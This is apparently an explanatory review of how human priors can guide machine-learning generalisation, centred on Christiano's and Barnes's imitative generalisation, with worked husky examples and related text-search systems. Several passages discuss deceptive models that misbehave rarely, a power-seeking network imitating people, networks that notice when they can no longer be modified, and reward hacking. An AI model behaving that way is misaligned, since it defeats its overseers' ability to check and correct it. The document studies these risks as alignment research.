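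This model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' choices. Multiplying the prior for "dog", "truck" and "pepper" by ten raised it to 0.99. The extra factor made little difference to the correlation with the children's choices (0.91 without it, 0.89 with it), which suggests that adults acquire this preference through long experience of words. Xu and Tenenbaum interpret it as a belief about how people talk, since adults usually say "dog" rather than "Dalmatian" or "animal", and not about which categories are natural. A machine that copied adults' word learning would therefore copy some of their naming habits along with their knowledge of the world.

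The close fit does not explain where the prior comes from, because the similarity ratings came from the same adults who had done the word-learning task, and these adults were instructed to rate similarity by whatever had mattered in their choices. The experiments are better evidence for how people combine a prior with examples.

### What a language can and cannot carry

Measuring similarity for every category a machine might need would be impractical, but language may offer a shortcut. Over generations, speakers keep words for the categories they find useful, so they can state a natural rule in a shorter sentence than a contrived one like the "grue" rule. A description-length prior that uses English would therefore carry some of the speakers' preferences without anyone listing them.

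The first step of the argument is plausible, but what is useful depends on who is speaking and when. The Japanese- and English-speaking children divided the same objects differently. Vocabularies also preserve mistakes. European languages had everyday words for "witch" while courts were executing people for witchcraft, and chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that does not exist.

Short sentences can state errors and prejudices as easily as natural rules. "Heavy things fall faster than light ones" is short and seems obvious to many people, but it is false in a vacuum. "Left-handed people are unlucky" is even shorter, and it is a prejudice. Both sentences use only categories that people find useful, but connect them wrongly. A prior based on how often people write something could favour a common prejudice over a true statement that few people have made.

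Unwanted rules don't always need long sentences, either. "Huskies are the dogs on snow" is about as short as "huskies are dogs that look like wolves". People prefer the second because they know that a dog stays the same breed when it walks off the snow. Preferring short sentences may therefore work well against rules like "grue" but poorly against the spurious correlations that trouble image classifiers. A better prior is based on how plausible a sentence is, and Kevin Ellis (2023) fits such a prior to people's answers.

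Some rules cannot be adequately put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people can recognise a face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, even found that describing a robber's face after watching a video made people worse at picking him out of a line-up. A replication across many laboratories in 2014 confirmed the effect, though its size depended on when people wrote the description. The phrase "Anna's face" helps only a listener who already knows what Anna looks like. In such cases language can indicate which of its existing categories a learner should use, but the learner has to get the category itself from somewhere else, such as earlier training on pictures.

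### Training agents on people's descriptions

If descriptions carry human priors, training a network on them should make it generalise more like a person. Kumar, Correa and colleagues tested this in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines* (2022). Their agents uncovered tiles on a small grid to find the red ones while avoiding the blue. They trained on many grids so that they could learn to solve new ones quickly.

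The researchers obtained patterns that people find natural by showing someone a grid with one tile hidden, asking for its colour, and using the resulting grid for the next guess. Over many rounds, the grids came to reflect what people expect a pattern to look like. For comparison, the researchers generated grids with a neural network that had similar statistics but lacked the structure people had put in. People did better on the human patterns than on the comparison grids, but agents with ordinary training did not.

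Other agents were also trained to predict a numerical representation of a person's sentence describing the grid, and these agents behaved more like people. Artificial descriptions that spelled out the grid in less abstract terms helped less, so extra text about the task was not enough. The researchers also tried computer programs as descriptions, and these helped more when they could use new, reusable building blocks learned from the grids.

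Kumar and colleagues conclude that abstraction is what matters, and that both human sentences and the better programs provide it. This supports the idea that descriptions can transfer a prior, but it weakens the case that ordinary language is special. The result also concerns how closely models resemble people on small abstract patterns, which are neither true nor false. On a question such as whether heavy things fall faster, a model that resembles people more closely could make more mistakes.

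### Asking a language model what is plausible

A language model has read far more descriptions than any researcher could collect for a single task, so one can also ask it for a prior directly. Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *LMPriors*. For choosing which variables a predictor should use, they give the model a description of the task and of each variable, and ask whether the variable is relevant. The score is the difference between two log probabilities:

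score = log P("yes") − log P("no")

The predictor keeps variables whose score exceeds a threshold. When the task is to identify huskies, a model with ordinary knowledge of dogs should give a low score to "share of white pixels in the lower half of the picture", even if that variable predicted every label in D. Choi and colleagues report that such priors also helped determine which of two variables causes the other and helped make a learning agent avoid harmful side effects.

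The method depends on people having named and described the variables. A classifier that works from raw pixels has no variable called "snow" to ask about. The language model's answers may also contain the same prejudices as the text it learned from. If the model rates someone's postcode as relevant to whether they will repay a loan, the same score could reflect either a useful economic fact or an old pattern of discrimination.

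Zhu and Griffiths (2024) compared GPT-4's priors with people's in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They gave GPT-4 some data d and asked it for an estimate h, then generated new data from that estimate and asked again, many times. If the model draws each estimate from P(h | d), and the new data come from P(d | h), the estimates eventually follow the prior P(h), whatever the initial data. Psychologists had already used this method to study how people judge causes, proportions and everyday quantities. In all three areas, GPT-4's priors qualitatively resembled people's. The method assumes that the model answers roughly as a Bayesian learner would, which is hard to verify.

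A model can also reflect people's beliefs about human behaviour without accurately predicting the behaviour itself. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' predictions with a large set of human choices between gambles. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted more rational choices than people made. People make a similar mistake about one another, and when the task was to infer something from another person's choices, the models' answers correlated strongly with people's. Such a model would be a good source for what people expect of each other, but a poorer one for what they do. Newer models may differ on either measure.

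Statisticians have begun using priors elicited from language models where data are scarce. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, ask a language model for priors on the parameters of simple predictive models. They estimate that this saved more than six months of collecting labels on one task, predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensor recordings. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*. They asked three models about heart disease and concrete strength. All three got the direction of every association right, such as men's higher risk of heart disease, but their more specific priors were often too confident and did not fit the data. In an underspecified problem, more data would not correct that overconfidence.

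## Imitative generalisation, a scheme for learning prior and likelihood together

Choosing a hypothesis requires combining the prior with data. Bayes' rule gives the method, but a person applying it by hand would have to study every example in D, which may contain billions. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed that people make small judgements of plausibility while machine learning processes the large number of examples. Barnes described a simplified version, called imitative generalisation, in the post that introduced the husky example.

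Christiano's example is forecasting. D might contain questions from the past few years with their outcomes, and D* questions about the coming years that matter for planning. A network trained on D and applied to D* would extrapolate according to its default biases, such as a preference for small weights. Christiano thinks these biases are far from what a person would believe after learning from the same data. He calls this a safety problem because it can make a network generalise in ways nobody wants.

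### From reading the data to reading a briefing

If D and D* are both small and human-level forecasts are good enough, there is no need for machine learning. A human forecaster can study all of D, learn what they can from it and answer every question in D*. The prior is human because a human does all the inference.

Now suppose D* contains a million questions. The forecaster studies D as before but answers only a few thousand questions, drawn at random from D*. A network learns to predict the forecaster's answers and then answers the rest. The forecaster's beliefs still determine what the past implies about the future, and the network only has to extend the answers to more questions of the same kind.

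The full proposal is for a D too large for anyone to study, so Christiano replaces it with a text, z. In the basic version, z is a few pages of background material, which might include methods for extrapolating trends, assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. The forecaster assumes z is true and answers a sample of D* as before. Since nobody has read D, nobody can write z themselves, and a computer has to search for it using a score that favours the text a person would have believed if they had learned from all of D.

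### The objective

The score comes from Bayes' rule, with texts as the hypotheses. If the labels in D are independent of one another once z is fixed, the likelihood of z is a product with one factor for each example. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the objective:

z* = the z that maximises log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all (x, y) in D

Here x is an input and y is its correct label. Prior(z) is the probability a person gives to z before seeing any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person gives to label y for input x, assuming z is true. The remaining term in Bayes' rule, the overall probability of the data, is the same for every z, so it doesn't affect which z is most probable. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives this derivation.

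The independence assumption lets a person judge how plausible z is by itself and what z implies about one photograph at a time. However, z must then contain everything a person could learn from one example about another. Someone who looked through fifty labelled huskies would get better at recognising the next one, but that improvement doesn't count towards the score unless z states what they learned.

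In Barnes's version, z is a guide to labelling photographs, with entries such as "a greyhound is a tall, very skinny dog". The people who use it know what dogs are but not what the breeds are called.

### The procedure

A search might consider ten thousand guides. Testing each on 200 photographs would take two million judgements, so people judge only a sample and networks learn to predict the rest. The procedure has six steps:

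1. People judge how plausible various guides are, without seeing the labelled photographs. One network, the prior model, learns to predict these judgements.
2. People look at a photograph from D together with a guide, and judge how probable each label is if the guide is right. Another network, the likelihood model, learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search procedure looks for the guide with the highest total score, using the two networks to estimate both terms of the objective.
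4. As the search reaches new kinds of guide, people judge a fresh sample, and both networks train on the new judgements. The search then continues.
5. People use the winning guide, z*, to label a random sample of D*.
6. A last network learns to predict these labels and then labels the rest of D*.

Step 4 is needed because a search for high scores also finds texts that score higher than they should. A likelihood model trained on ordinary sentences might label every photograph correctly when given a strange string of words that a person would find meaningless. New human judgements would expose the error. Christiano notes that the likelihood model has to be accurate only for texts close to the current z, which may make it much easier to learn than a model that works for every possible text.

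### Scoring two rules for huskies

The numbers in this example are invented. Scores use natural logarithms and are measured in nats, so a guide that leads by one nat is about 2.72 times as probable as the other.

Suppose D contains 200 photographs of huskies, all on snow. A person could label them using the guide "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" or the guide "a husky is any picture whose lower half is mostly white". With either guide, the person gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on each photograph, so only the prior can separate the two. If people find the first guide 1,000 times as plausible as the second, it wins because its log prior is higher by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

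The first guide may fit the photographs less well than the pixel rule, however. Malamutes are also large and fluffy and look like wolves, so someone following the first guide might give "husky" a probability of only 0.80. It is easy to see whether the lower half of a picture is white, so the probability under the pixel rule is still 0.99. Each photograph now favours the pixel rule by ln(0.99 ÷ 0.80), about 0.213 nats, and 200 photographs favour it by 42.6. After subtracting the 6.9 nats from the prior, the pixel rule moves ahead at the 33rd photograph and ends 35.7 nats ahead, although everyone involved considers it absurd.

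The prior alone could reverse this result only if people found the dog sentence more than 3 × 10¹⁸ times as plausible as the pixel rule. Making the sentence more precise is a more realistic remedy. If people find the more precise sentence 1,000 times as plausible as the pixel rule, it beats the rule over 200 photographs when the probability it gives each label is above about 0.957. Over 2,000 photographs, that probability must be above about 0.987.

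Precision may also make a guide less plausible, because each added detail could be wrong. Suppose a longer guide mentions pointed ears, a curled tail and a pale mask on the face. It scores 0.98 per photograph, but people find it only 100 times as plausible as the pixel rule. The table compares each guide with the pixel rule over 200 photographs.

| Guide | Probability of the right label | Lead from the prior, nats | Lead from the fit, nats | Total lead, nats |
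|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog sentence, equal fit | 0.99 | +6.9 | 0 | +6.9 |
| Dog sentence, too vague | 0.80 | +6.9 | −42.6 | −35.7 |
| Longer, more precise guide | 0.98 | +4.6 | −2.0 | +2.6 |

The longer guide scores higher here but would score lower after about 450 photographs. The arithmetic is the same as for Marty and colleagues' switching points, with a person's prior in place of description length. A human prior can therefore decide between rules that fit equally well, but it gives only limited protection against a bad rule that fits slightly better. For the scheme to work on a large D, the search has to find a guide that is both believable and almost as accurate as the best alternative.

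The search could also improve the fit by adding a true remark about the data, such as "in this collection, the huskies are all on snow". People would find this plausible as an accident of how someone took the photographs, and it would help them label D. It needn't mislead them on D*, because it describes only the collection. "Huskies live on snow" would help just as much on D but could make people doubt that a dog on grass is a husky, so the outcome depends on whether people judge the first remark much more plausible than the second.

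In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes described a harder rival, a guide consisting of the single instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. Suppose the network gives the correct label for each photograph a probability of 0.999, and the best written guide gives it 0.98. Over 100,000 photographs, the instruction gains about 1,920 nats, and no ordinary degree of distrust would outweigh that. People would then be relying on a network whose behaviour on D* nobody understands, which is the problem they started with. Barnes hopes that a guide that makes some of the network's structure explicit could score higher than the bare instruction, but she said it was unclear how to write hypotheses that do this.

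### Why each network works on familiar cases

All these steps are meant to avoid training a network on one kind of input and trusting it on another. The likelihood model learns from photographs in D, and the search uses it only on photographs in D. The last network learns from a random sample of D* and labels the rest of D*. The prior model judges guides similar to those people have recently judged, provided people keep supplying new judgements as the search reaches new guides. People, rather than a network, generalise from huskies on snow to huskies on grass when they read the guide and look at the new photographs.

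Random sampling also makes the last network easy to check. Anyone can draw another photograph from D*, give it to a person with the guide, and compare the person's answer with the network's. If the network disagreed with people on more than 1 per cent of D*, a test on 300 random photographs would reveal at least one disagreement about 95 per cent of the time. The test measures agreement with people using z*, so if the guide describes greyhounds wrongly, the people and the network will make the same mistake and the test will miss it.

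The argument assumes that networks can learn to imitate people well given enough examples of the right kind. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* acknowledges that with weaker networks, the result would depend on both human and machine abilities.

It also treats "the same kind of input" as a simple idea. The search selects guides for their high scores, so the guides that the prior model scores aren't random draws from a fixed source. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that real data don't come from one unchanging distribution, and that the last network might learn to track the passage of time or to recognise when nobody can modify it any more. A random sample taken today would not test for either.

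### Does the problem return one step later?

The last network also has inductive biases. ESRogs, commenting on Christiano's post, asked whether this brings back the original problem, since a network's strange prior would now shape its predictions of what people would say. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many examples from D* as they need, and that networks do well under those conditions. Jordan's ImageNet experiment supports him on average accuracy, since separately trained networks did about equally well on familiar pictures.

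Another reader, wangscarpet, observed that two networks with different architectures would still answer some questions differently after training on the same human labels, so some of the generalisation must come from the network. Christiano had written that the generalisation came entirely from human beliefs, and he explained in the thread that he meant generalisation from one distribution to another.

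Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more serious worry about rare failures. Suppose people label N examples, and the network then answers 10N more from the same pool. If the network gives catastrophic answers at random, once in 10N cases on average, it has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none on the N training examples and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in the next 10N answers. Evan Hubinger agreed that, with finite data, training could still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves in some fraction of cases.

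Christiano accepted that random sampling puts a limit only on average quality, and that developers would need another method for failures too rare to appear in training. They might use adversarial training, in which they look for inputs that make the network fail and train on those. He argued that such methods are no use to people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and that z* would supply the missing knowledge. That seems right for failures that are visible in the answers, but the scheme does much less about why a network fails. A network that aimed to gain power could imitate people's answers for as long as doing so served that aim, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds no strong argument that imitative generalisation rules this out.

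Viktoria Malyasova asked whether a classifier trained in this way, with D and D* as random halves of one image collection, would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, to make a network give the wrong answer. Christiano said the classifier would still be vulnerable. The last network approximates human judgements, as do existing image classifiers, whose training labels came from people. A better guide changes which labels people give but doesn't make the network that learns those labels more robust.

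### Where the knowledge is stored

Charlie Steiner questioned how knowledge would be divided between the text z and the likelihood model. The model may have far more parameters than z has words, so it could store facts about the data in those parameters. A search might then settle on a z that contains little information, because the likelihood model already encodes which dogs are huskies.

Christiano's answer is that the likelihood model is trained to predict the label a person would choose given z, rather than the correct label. If the guide z contains nothing useful about huskies, a person will be unsure, and the model's prediction should be uncertain too. Knowledge can improve the score only if it is in z, where it can change what a person would say.

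This works only as well as the likelihood model imitates human judgement. Suppose the model has seen many huskies in earlier training and assigns the right label a probability of 0.95, where a person using the guide would assign 0.80. The guide's score will then be too high, because it partly reflects knowledge that the guide doesn't contain. People who later use the guide to label D* will do worse than the score suggested. Developers could detect the gap by regularly comparing the model's predictions with new human judgements.

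Readers of Barnes's post asked about a simpler alternative, in which a system predicts the future and explains its reasoning, and people penalise explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would force the explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction, so an acceptable explanation would be little evidence of how the system would behave in new cases. In imitative generalisation, people have to use z to make predictions, so a z that merely sounds good will score badly on D.

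One reader illustrated the point with battles. In the past, an army of 50 beat an army of 5, and an army of 150 beat an army of 15. An army of 50 is now about to meet an army of 10. At least three explanations fit the record:

- The larger army wins.
- An army with an even number of soldiers beats one with an odd number.
- An army wins if it is exactly ten times the size of its opponent.

A person using the first hypothesis will predict a win for the 50, while one using either of the others has to guess. All three fit the past perfectly, so the scheme chooses the one people find plausible.

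### Why not simply ask people what the task is?

The winning guide in effect describes what someone would think the task is after studying D. A reader of Barnes's post suggested skipping the prior and the likelihood and asking people for that description directly. Barnes agreed that this could work in her dog example, which is only an illustration, because people could consult an existing guide to breeds or look through the photographs and take notes.

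She intends the scheme for cases where D is too large, or its pattern too complicated, for anyone to form the right view by reading it. People can still judge how plausible a statement is and what it implies about one example, even if they could never have found it themselves. A reader of Christiano's post gave the example of planetary motion. Few people could derive the laws of motion from a long table of positions, but many could use the laws, once stated, to predict where a planet will be.

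The same example shows how heavily the scheme relies on human priors. Before seeing any data, many people would have given Newton's laws a low probability, since everyday objects slow down and stop unless something keeps pushing them. One reader objected that people judge even simple claims about the world poorly, which is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that science mostly supplies more data, which changes the likelihood, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data. She added that people who trusted a network's prior more than their own could choose to use it.

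Her reply is convincing when the data can correct a bad prior. If Newton's laws fit each observation even slightly better than everyday intuition does, enough observations will overcome people's doubts. In an underspecified problem, though, the data can't correct a mistaken prior, and the mistake will affect every label the scheme produces on D*.

### One best guide or a full posterior

The objective as written selects the single z with the highest posterior probability, which statisticians call a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that the published descriptions are hard to read any other way. Barnes said on AXRP that a point estimate was not the intention, and Christiano wrote that z should express a whole posterior. His example is a z stating that a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is equally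 likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3.

Whether z expresses doubt matters most when the leading hypotheses are almost equally probable. Suppose people consider the dog rule 60 per cent likely and the pixel rule 40 per cent likely, and the two fit D equally well. For a husky on grass, the dog rule gives "husky" a probability of 0.99, and the pixel rule gives it 0.01. A person who has only the best rule will answer 0.99, while a person whose guide records the doubt will answer 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, and may ask somebody who knows dogs.

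To allow for doubt, let q be a probability distribution over hypotheses h, and let z be a text that describes q. Christiano replaces the prior term with a penalty for moving away from the prior:

score(q) = (average of log P(D | h), with h drawn from q) − KL(q ‖ prior)

KL(q ‖ prior) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) ÷ prior(h)], summed over all h

The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals the prior and positive otherwise. The score is highest when q is the Bayesian posterior. In the husky tie, log P(D | h) is the same for both rules, so changing the odds adds a penalty without improving the fit, and the best q stays at the prior's 60 to 40.

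Barnes also says in the appendix that, with this penalty, the scheme matches a correct Bayesian update. This is true if we calculate the fit separately for each hypothesis and then average the results, as in the formula. But a person reading a guide that expresses doubt would more naturally combine the hypotheses into one probability for each photograph. Scoring those combined probabilities can produce a different q, so the scheme then matches Bayes' rule only approximately.

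### Judging a long text as a whole

People may be able to judge how plausible a single sentence is, but the objective needs a probability for the entire guide. Geoffrey Irving describes this obstacle in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). He imagines a list of near-paraphrases, beginning with "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf", followed at the end by the unrelated sentence "tomatoes are usually red". Suppose each sentence has a probability of 0.9. The husky sentences are almost certain to be true or false together, so the probability that all of them are true is also about 0.9. Adding the tomato sentence, which is nearly independent of the others, lowers the probability to about 0.8.

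In a long guide, the difference can be decisive. If a thousand statements each have a probability of 0.99 and are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 4 in 100,000, a log probability of about -10 nats. If the statements are either all true or all false, the log probability is only -0.01 nats. The difference between the two cases is larger than the 6.9 nats that separated the dog sentence from the pixel rule.

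Sorting the statements into independent groups won't solve the problem in general. Irving points out that a long chain of sentences, each closely related to the next, can connect two unrelated sentences, so there is no natural place to draw a boundary.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that asking people about a few statements at a time isn't enough either. Take the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two are both true only when the roll is 1, which makes the third true as well, so the probability is one quarter for each pair and for all three together. Now replace the last statement with "the roll is 2 or 3". Each pair still has a probability of one quarter, but all three can never be true at once. A person who saw only pairs could not tell whether all the statements in a guide can be true together. Irving hopes that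 questions about small groups of statements will be good enough in practice if researchers understand where they fail and leave a margin for error.

In response to a similar worry about large sets of claims, Barnes suggested making people's work easier by asking them only whether a change makes a guide more or less plausible. This comparison suits a search that edits one sentence at a time, though the new sentence's plausibility may still depend on many others.

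Comparisons also lose information about how much more plausible one option is than another. In a common method for learning scores from choices, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one option to the other. If 90 per cent of people prefer the dog sentence to the pixel rule, the sentence's lead is ln 9, or 2.2 nats, whether they find it twice as plausible or a million times. Since the prior term is weighed against a fit measured over all of D, a prior on the wrong scale can change the winner. The longer husky guide in the table won by 2.6 nats because of a prior lead of 4.6, and it would lose if the prior lead learned from comparisons were less than 2.0.

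### Searching over text

Even with perfect judgements, someone still has to find z*. Gradient descent relies on small changes, but words can't change by small amounts, so a text has no gradient to follow. Changing "like a wolf" to "unlike a wolf", for example, reverses the advice. There are also 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible ten-word sentences with a vocabulary of 32,768 words.

Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people write candidate guides, or edit an existing one to make it more plausible or a better fit to the data. A network would learn to imitate people's edits, and the search would then consider only changes that a person might make. Christiano thought it plausible that this would be no harder than searching over neural networks, but he did not demonstrate it. Restricting the search this way is a drawback if nobody would guess the pattern in D.

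Christiano wants a method that can compete with ordinary training. If finding z* took far more computing power than fitting a network to D directly, developers would have a strong reason to do that instead. He lists three ways his scheme could be harder: finding z may be harder than training a network, predicting people's answers given any z may be harder than predicting labels, and doing both together may add further difficulty.

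The scheme would also have to perform competitively. A forecaster with a few pages of notes will usually do worse than one who has spent years practising on D, and people often recognise a breed more easily from pictures than from a description. Barnes suggests adding diagrams to the guide. She and Christiano also consider making z a whole library or an annotated neural network, which people would consult with the help of AI methods such as amplification and debate.

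In her post, Barnes describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and on AXRP she said that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work as it stood. Evidence about the complete scheme was still scarce in 2026. In a related experiment that year, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite another model's instructions to earn a higher reward. In two of the three tasks, none of the instructions they found earned as much reward as adjusting the model's weights did. A commenter noted the similarity to imitative generalisation, which they called promising but underspecified, and said they knew of no experiments on the older idea.

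## Systems that learn by searching over sentences

Several research groups have built working systems similar in design to imitative generalisation. These systems store what they learn as text, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". An interpreter, usually a neural network, takes the text and a new input and produces an answer. The system learns by searching for a text that improves the interpreter's answers.

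In Bayesian terms, the interpreter supplies the likelihood, because it determines how probable each training label is under a given sentence. A proposer suggests the candidate sentences. One of the systems below has an explicit prior, scoring the plausibility of every candidate as imitative generalisation would. In the others, much of the prior comes from the proposer, because a sentence it never suggests can't be chosen, however well it fits the training data.

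### Descriptions in place of weights

Andreas, Klein and Levine introduced the design in *Learning with Latent Language* (2017). They expected language to steer a learner towards rules that people find useful, since it easily conveys a rule like "left of the circle" but not one based on the average colour saturation of a few particular pixels.

Their system begins with practice tasks that come with both examples and descriptions. From these, one network learns to interpret, which for pictures means estimating the probability that a picture matches a description. Another network learns to propose a description for a set of examples, much as a captioning program would. The system then gets a new task with only a few examples and no description. It draws 10 candidates from the proposer for a picture task, or 100 for a task with words, and keeps the best:

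w* = the w that minimises Σ loss(f(x; w), y), summed over all examples (x, y)

Here f(x; w) is the interpreter's output for input x given description w. The formula has no prior term, so when two descriptions fit equally well, any preference between them comes from the proposer, which learned from the practice tasks what descriptions usually look like.

In the picture tasks, the system received four images that shared a feature, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to decide whether a fifth image had it too. In the string tasks, it received five words altered by a hidden rule and had to alter a sixth in the same way. A program generated the training descriptions for the pictures. For the strings, online workers looked at examples and wrote what they thought the rule was.

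| Method | Pictures: test accuracy, % | Strings: test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (pictures) or copying the word unchanged (strings) | 50 | 18 |
| Shared network with separate parameters for each task | 59 | 50 |
| Network trained to go straight from examples to answers | 64 | 62 |
| The same, also trained to predict descriptions | 64 | 59 |
| Search over descriptions | 70 | 76 |

Predicting descriptions as a side task did not improve the test scores, so the gain seems to come from making every decision depend on a description. Kumar and colleagues found that a similar side task made agents behave more like people, but they used different problems and a different measure of success.

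Andreas and colleagues also tried regular expressions, a formal notation for patterns in text, in place of English. On their validation problems, the system was 80 per cent accurate when it searched for English descriptions and 76 per cent accurate when it searched for regular expressions. They suggest that the variety of people's wording kept the system from fitting individual words too closely. Accuracy rose to 88 per cent when they supplied the correct regular expression. When they supplied a worker's English description, it was 75 per cent, lower than with the system's own descriptions, and some of the workers had written that they had no idea what the rule was.

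In a third task, an agent searched for treasure that was always buried at the same position relative to some landmark. The agent had no examples to start from, so its proposer acted purely as a prior, generating plausible descriptions of places. The agent followed each description and kept the one that earned the most reward. This let it try sensible destinations instead of random movements, and it quickly overtook an agent that had trained on the same tasks without descriptions.

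However, the descriptions the system chose for the pictures rarely matched the true ones, even when its answers were right. Sometimes several descriptions fit equally well. In other cases, the interpreter needed only part of a description, such as the fact that the concept involved a circle. Someone who read the descriptions to find out what the system had learned would often have got the wrong rule.

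### A prior fitted to people's judgements

In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) added an explicit prior and fitted it to human data. One of his tests was the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong. If the only example is 16, the concept could be square numbers, even numbers, powers of two or numbers ending in 6. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain that it is powers of two, though they still think 24 is more likely to belong than 23.

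In Ellis's model, each hypothesis is an English sentence. Codex, a language model trained on computer code, receives the examples and an adapted version of the instructions that people got, and proposes up to 100 sentences. Ellis's model then weights each sentence using Bayes' rule.

To calculate the likelihood, Codex translates the sentence into a short Python program, which the computer runs on every number from 1 to 100 to see which ones belong. If size(C) numbers belong, each of them has the probability

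P(x | C) = (1 − ε) ÷ size(C) + ε ÷ 100

and every other number has the probability ε ÷ 100, where ε is a small allowance for error. This is Xu and Tenenbaum's size principle with room for mistakes.

Ignoring ε, the four examples have a likelihood of (1/50)⁴ if the concept is even numbers. If it is the six powers of two from 2 to 64, the likelihood is (1/6)⁴, about 4,800 times as high. But the sentence "the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64" gives a likelihood of (1/4)⁴, about five times that of the powers of two, so only the prior can make this sentence less probable than "powers of two".

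Ellis compared two priors. One was the probability that an existing language model gave to the sentence. For the other, a small network turned the sentence into a list of 384 numbers, φ(C), and the model gave each of them a weight:

P(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

He chose the weights θ to match people's ratings by maximising the sum of r log p + (1 − r) log (1 − p) over all the ratings, where r is the average rating that a test number belongs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p is the model's probability that it belongs. Although the participants never rated or wrote a sentence, their judgements about numbers were enough to determine a prior over sentences. Such judgements may be easier to collect than direct judgements of how plausible a long guide is.

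With 50 to 100 proposed sentences, the fitted prior predicted held-out ratings very closely, whereas an earlier model of the same game used more than 5,000 hypotheses. The predictions were much worse when the hypotheses were written in Python instead of English, even after Ellis fitted a prior over the programs. This is some evidence that English itself encodes part of the human prior, although the ratings came from only eight people. GPT-4's own ratings were quite different from theirs, so the resemblance Zhu and Griffiths found between its priors and people's does not extend to every task.

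The larger test used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, which 1,596 people had tried to learn in an earlier experiment. In each round, participants saw between one and five shapes, picked those they thought belonged to the concept and then saw which ones did. Ellis used GPT-4 to propose 100 sentences per round and gave older examples less weight to imitate forgetting. The model explained 81 per cent of the variance in people's responses and came within 3 per cent of their accuracy. Fitting the prior was critical because the unfitted prior was too sensitive to how a sentence was phrased.

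A competing model searched through logical formulas, using 28 building blocks that the experiment's designer had picked for these concepts. It fitted the human data slightly less well, even with about a billion search steps. Ellis also tested two new concepts on 16 more people: "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". The competing model could not express either. His own model correctly predicted that people would learn the first within two rounds, but it predicted four rounds for the second, and people needed three.

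The model also reproduced some human errors. When the correct rule was that a shape had to be the largest overall and also blue, people seem to have learned "the largest blue one", and so did the model. Ellis could make the model slightly more accurate than people by fitting the prior to correct answers, but it then matched people's responses less well. Anyone using a human prior to guide a machine therefore has to decide whether to copy how people generalise or only the part that leads to right answers.

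This system comes closest to imitative generalisation of those here, because it has an explicit human prior and a separate likelihood. But it handles only abstract concepts, and Ellis says it does not cover those that depend on perception, such as "dog". The training sets are also small enough for a person to study. The work shows that a fitted prior over sentences can make a system generalise much as people do on new examples of the same kind, but it does not test what happens when D* differs from D.

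### Language models in every role

Language models can now apply a written rule without special training on descriptions, so later systems use them for nearly every part of the process. In *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2025), Xiao, Bamler and colleagues use one language model as a learner, which applies the current written rule to each input, and another as an optimiser. The optimiser receives the rule, a batch of inputs, the learner's answers and the correct answers, then rewrites the rule to reduce the errors. This resembles ordinary training, but with a few paragraphs of text in place of the weights. The optimiser can also change the type of rule during training, for example from a straight line to a curve.

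This system never calculates a prior or a likelihood. The optimiser's text depends on the errors it receives and on its own tendencies, which act as a prior that a user can add to in words. Suppose some measurements trace half a wave. A parabola and a sine curve could fit them about equally well but give very different predictions for later times. A user who knows that the measurements follow the tides can tell the optimiser that the pattern repeats, which counts against the parabola. This is an easy way to supply a human prior, but the user can't be sure how much weight the optimiser will give it.

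*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. After an agent has acted for a while, a language model compares its more and less successful attempts and writes a rule that might explain the difference. The agent then continues training with the rule as a guide. Reward replaces the likelihood, while the language model proposes the rules and biases the search toward strategies that are easy to describe.

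One of their tasks is a signalling game, in which a speaker has to direct a listener to rewards. Many arbitrary codes would work equally well between two machines, so the agents cannot choose between them by reward alone, but a rule in words can guide them towards a code that a human partner would expect. The researchers report that their agents' behaviour was easier to interpret and that sharing the rules helped people coordinate with the agents. Reading the rule reveals only part of what an agent has learned, however, because the rest of its policy is still stored as numbers.

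### Reading an exploit in a prompt

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more common. If the reward has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. The exploit is then hidden in the weights. In the prompt-rewriting experiment mentioned earlier, posted in February 2026, Biddulph and Carroll kept the weights fixed and changed only the model's instructions, an approach called prompt optimisation. They reasoned that any exploit learned this way would have to appear in writing.

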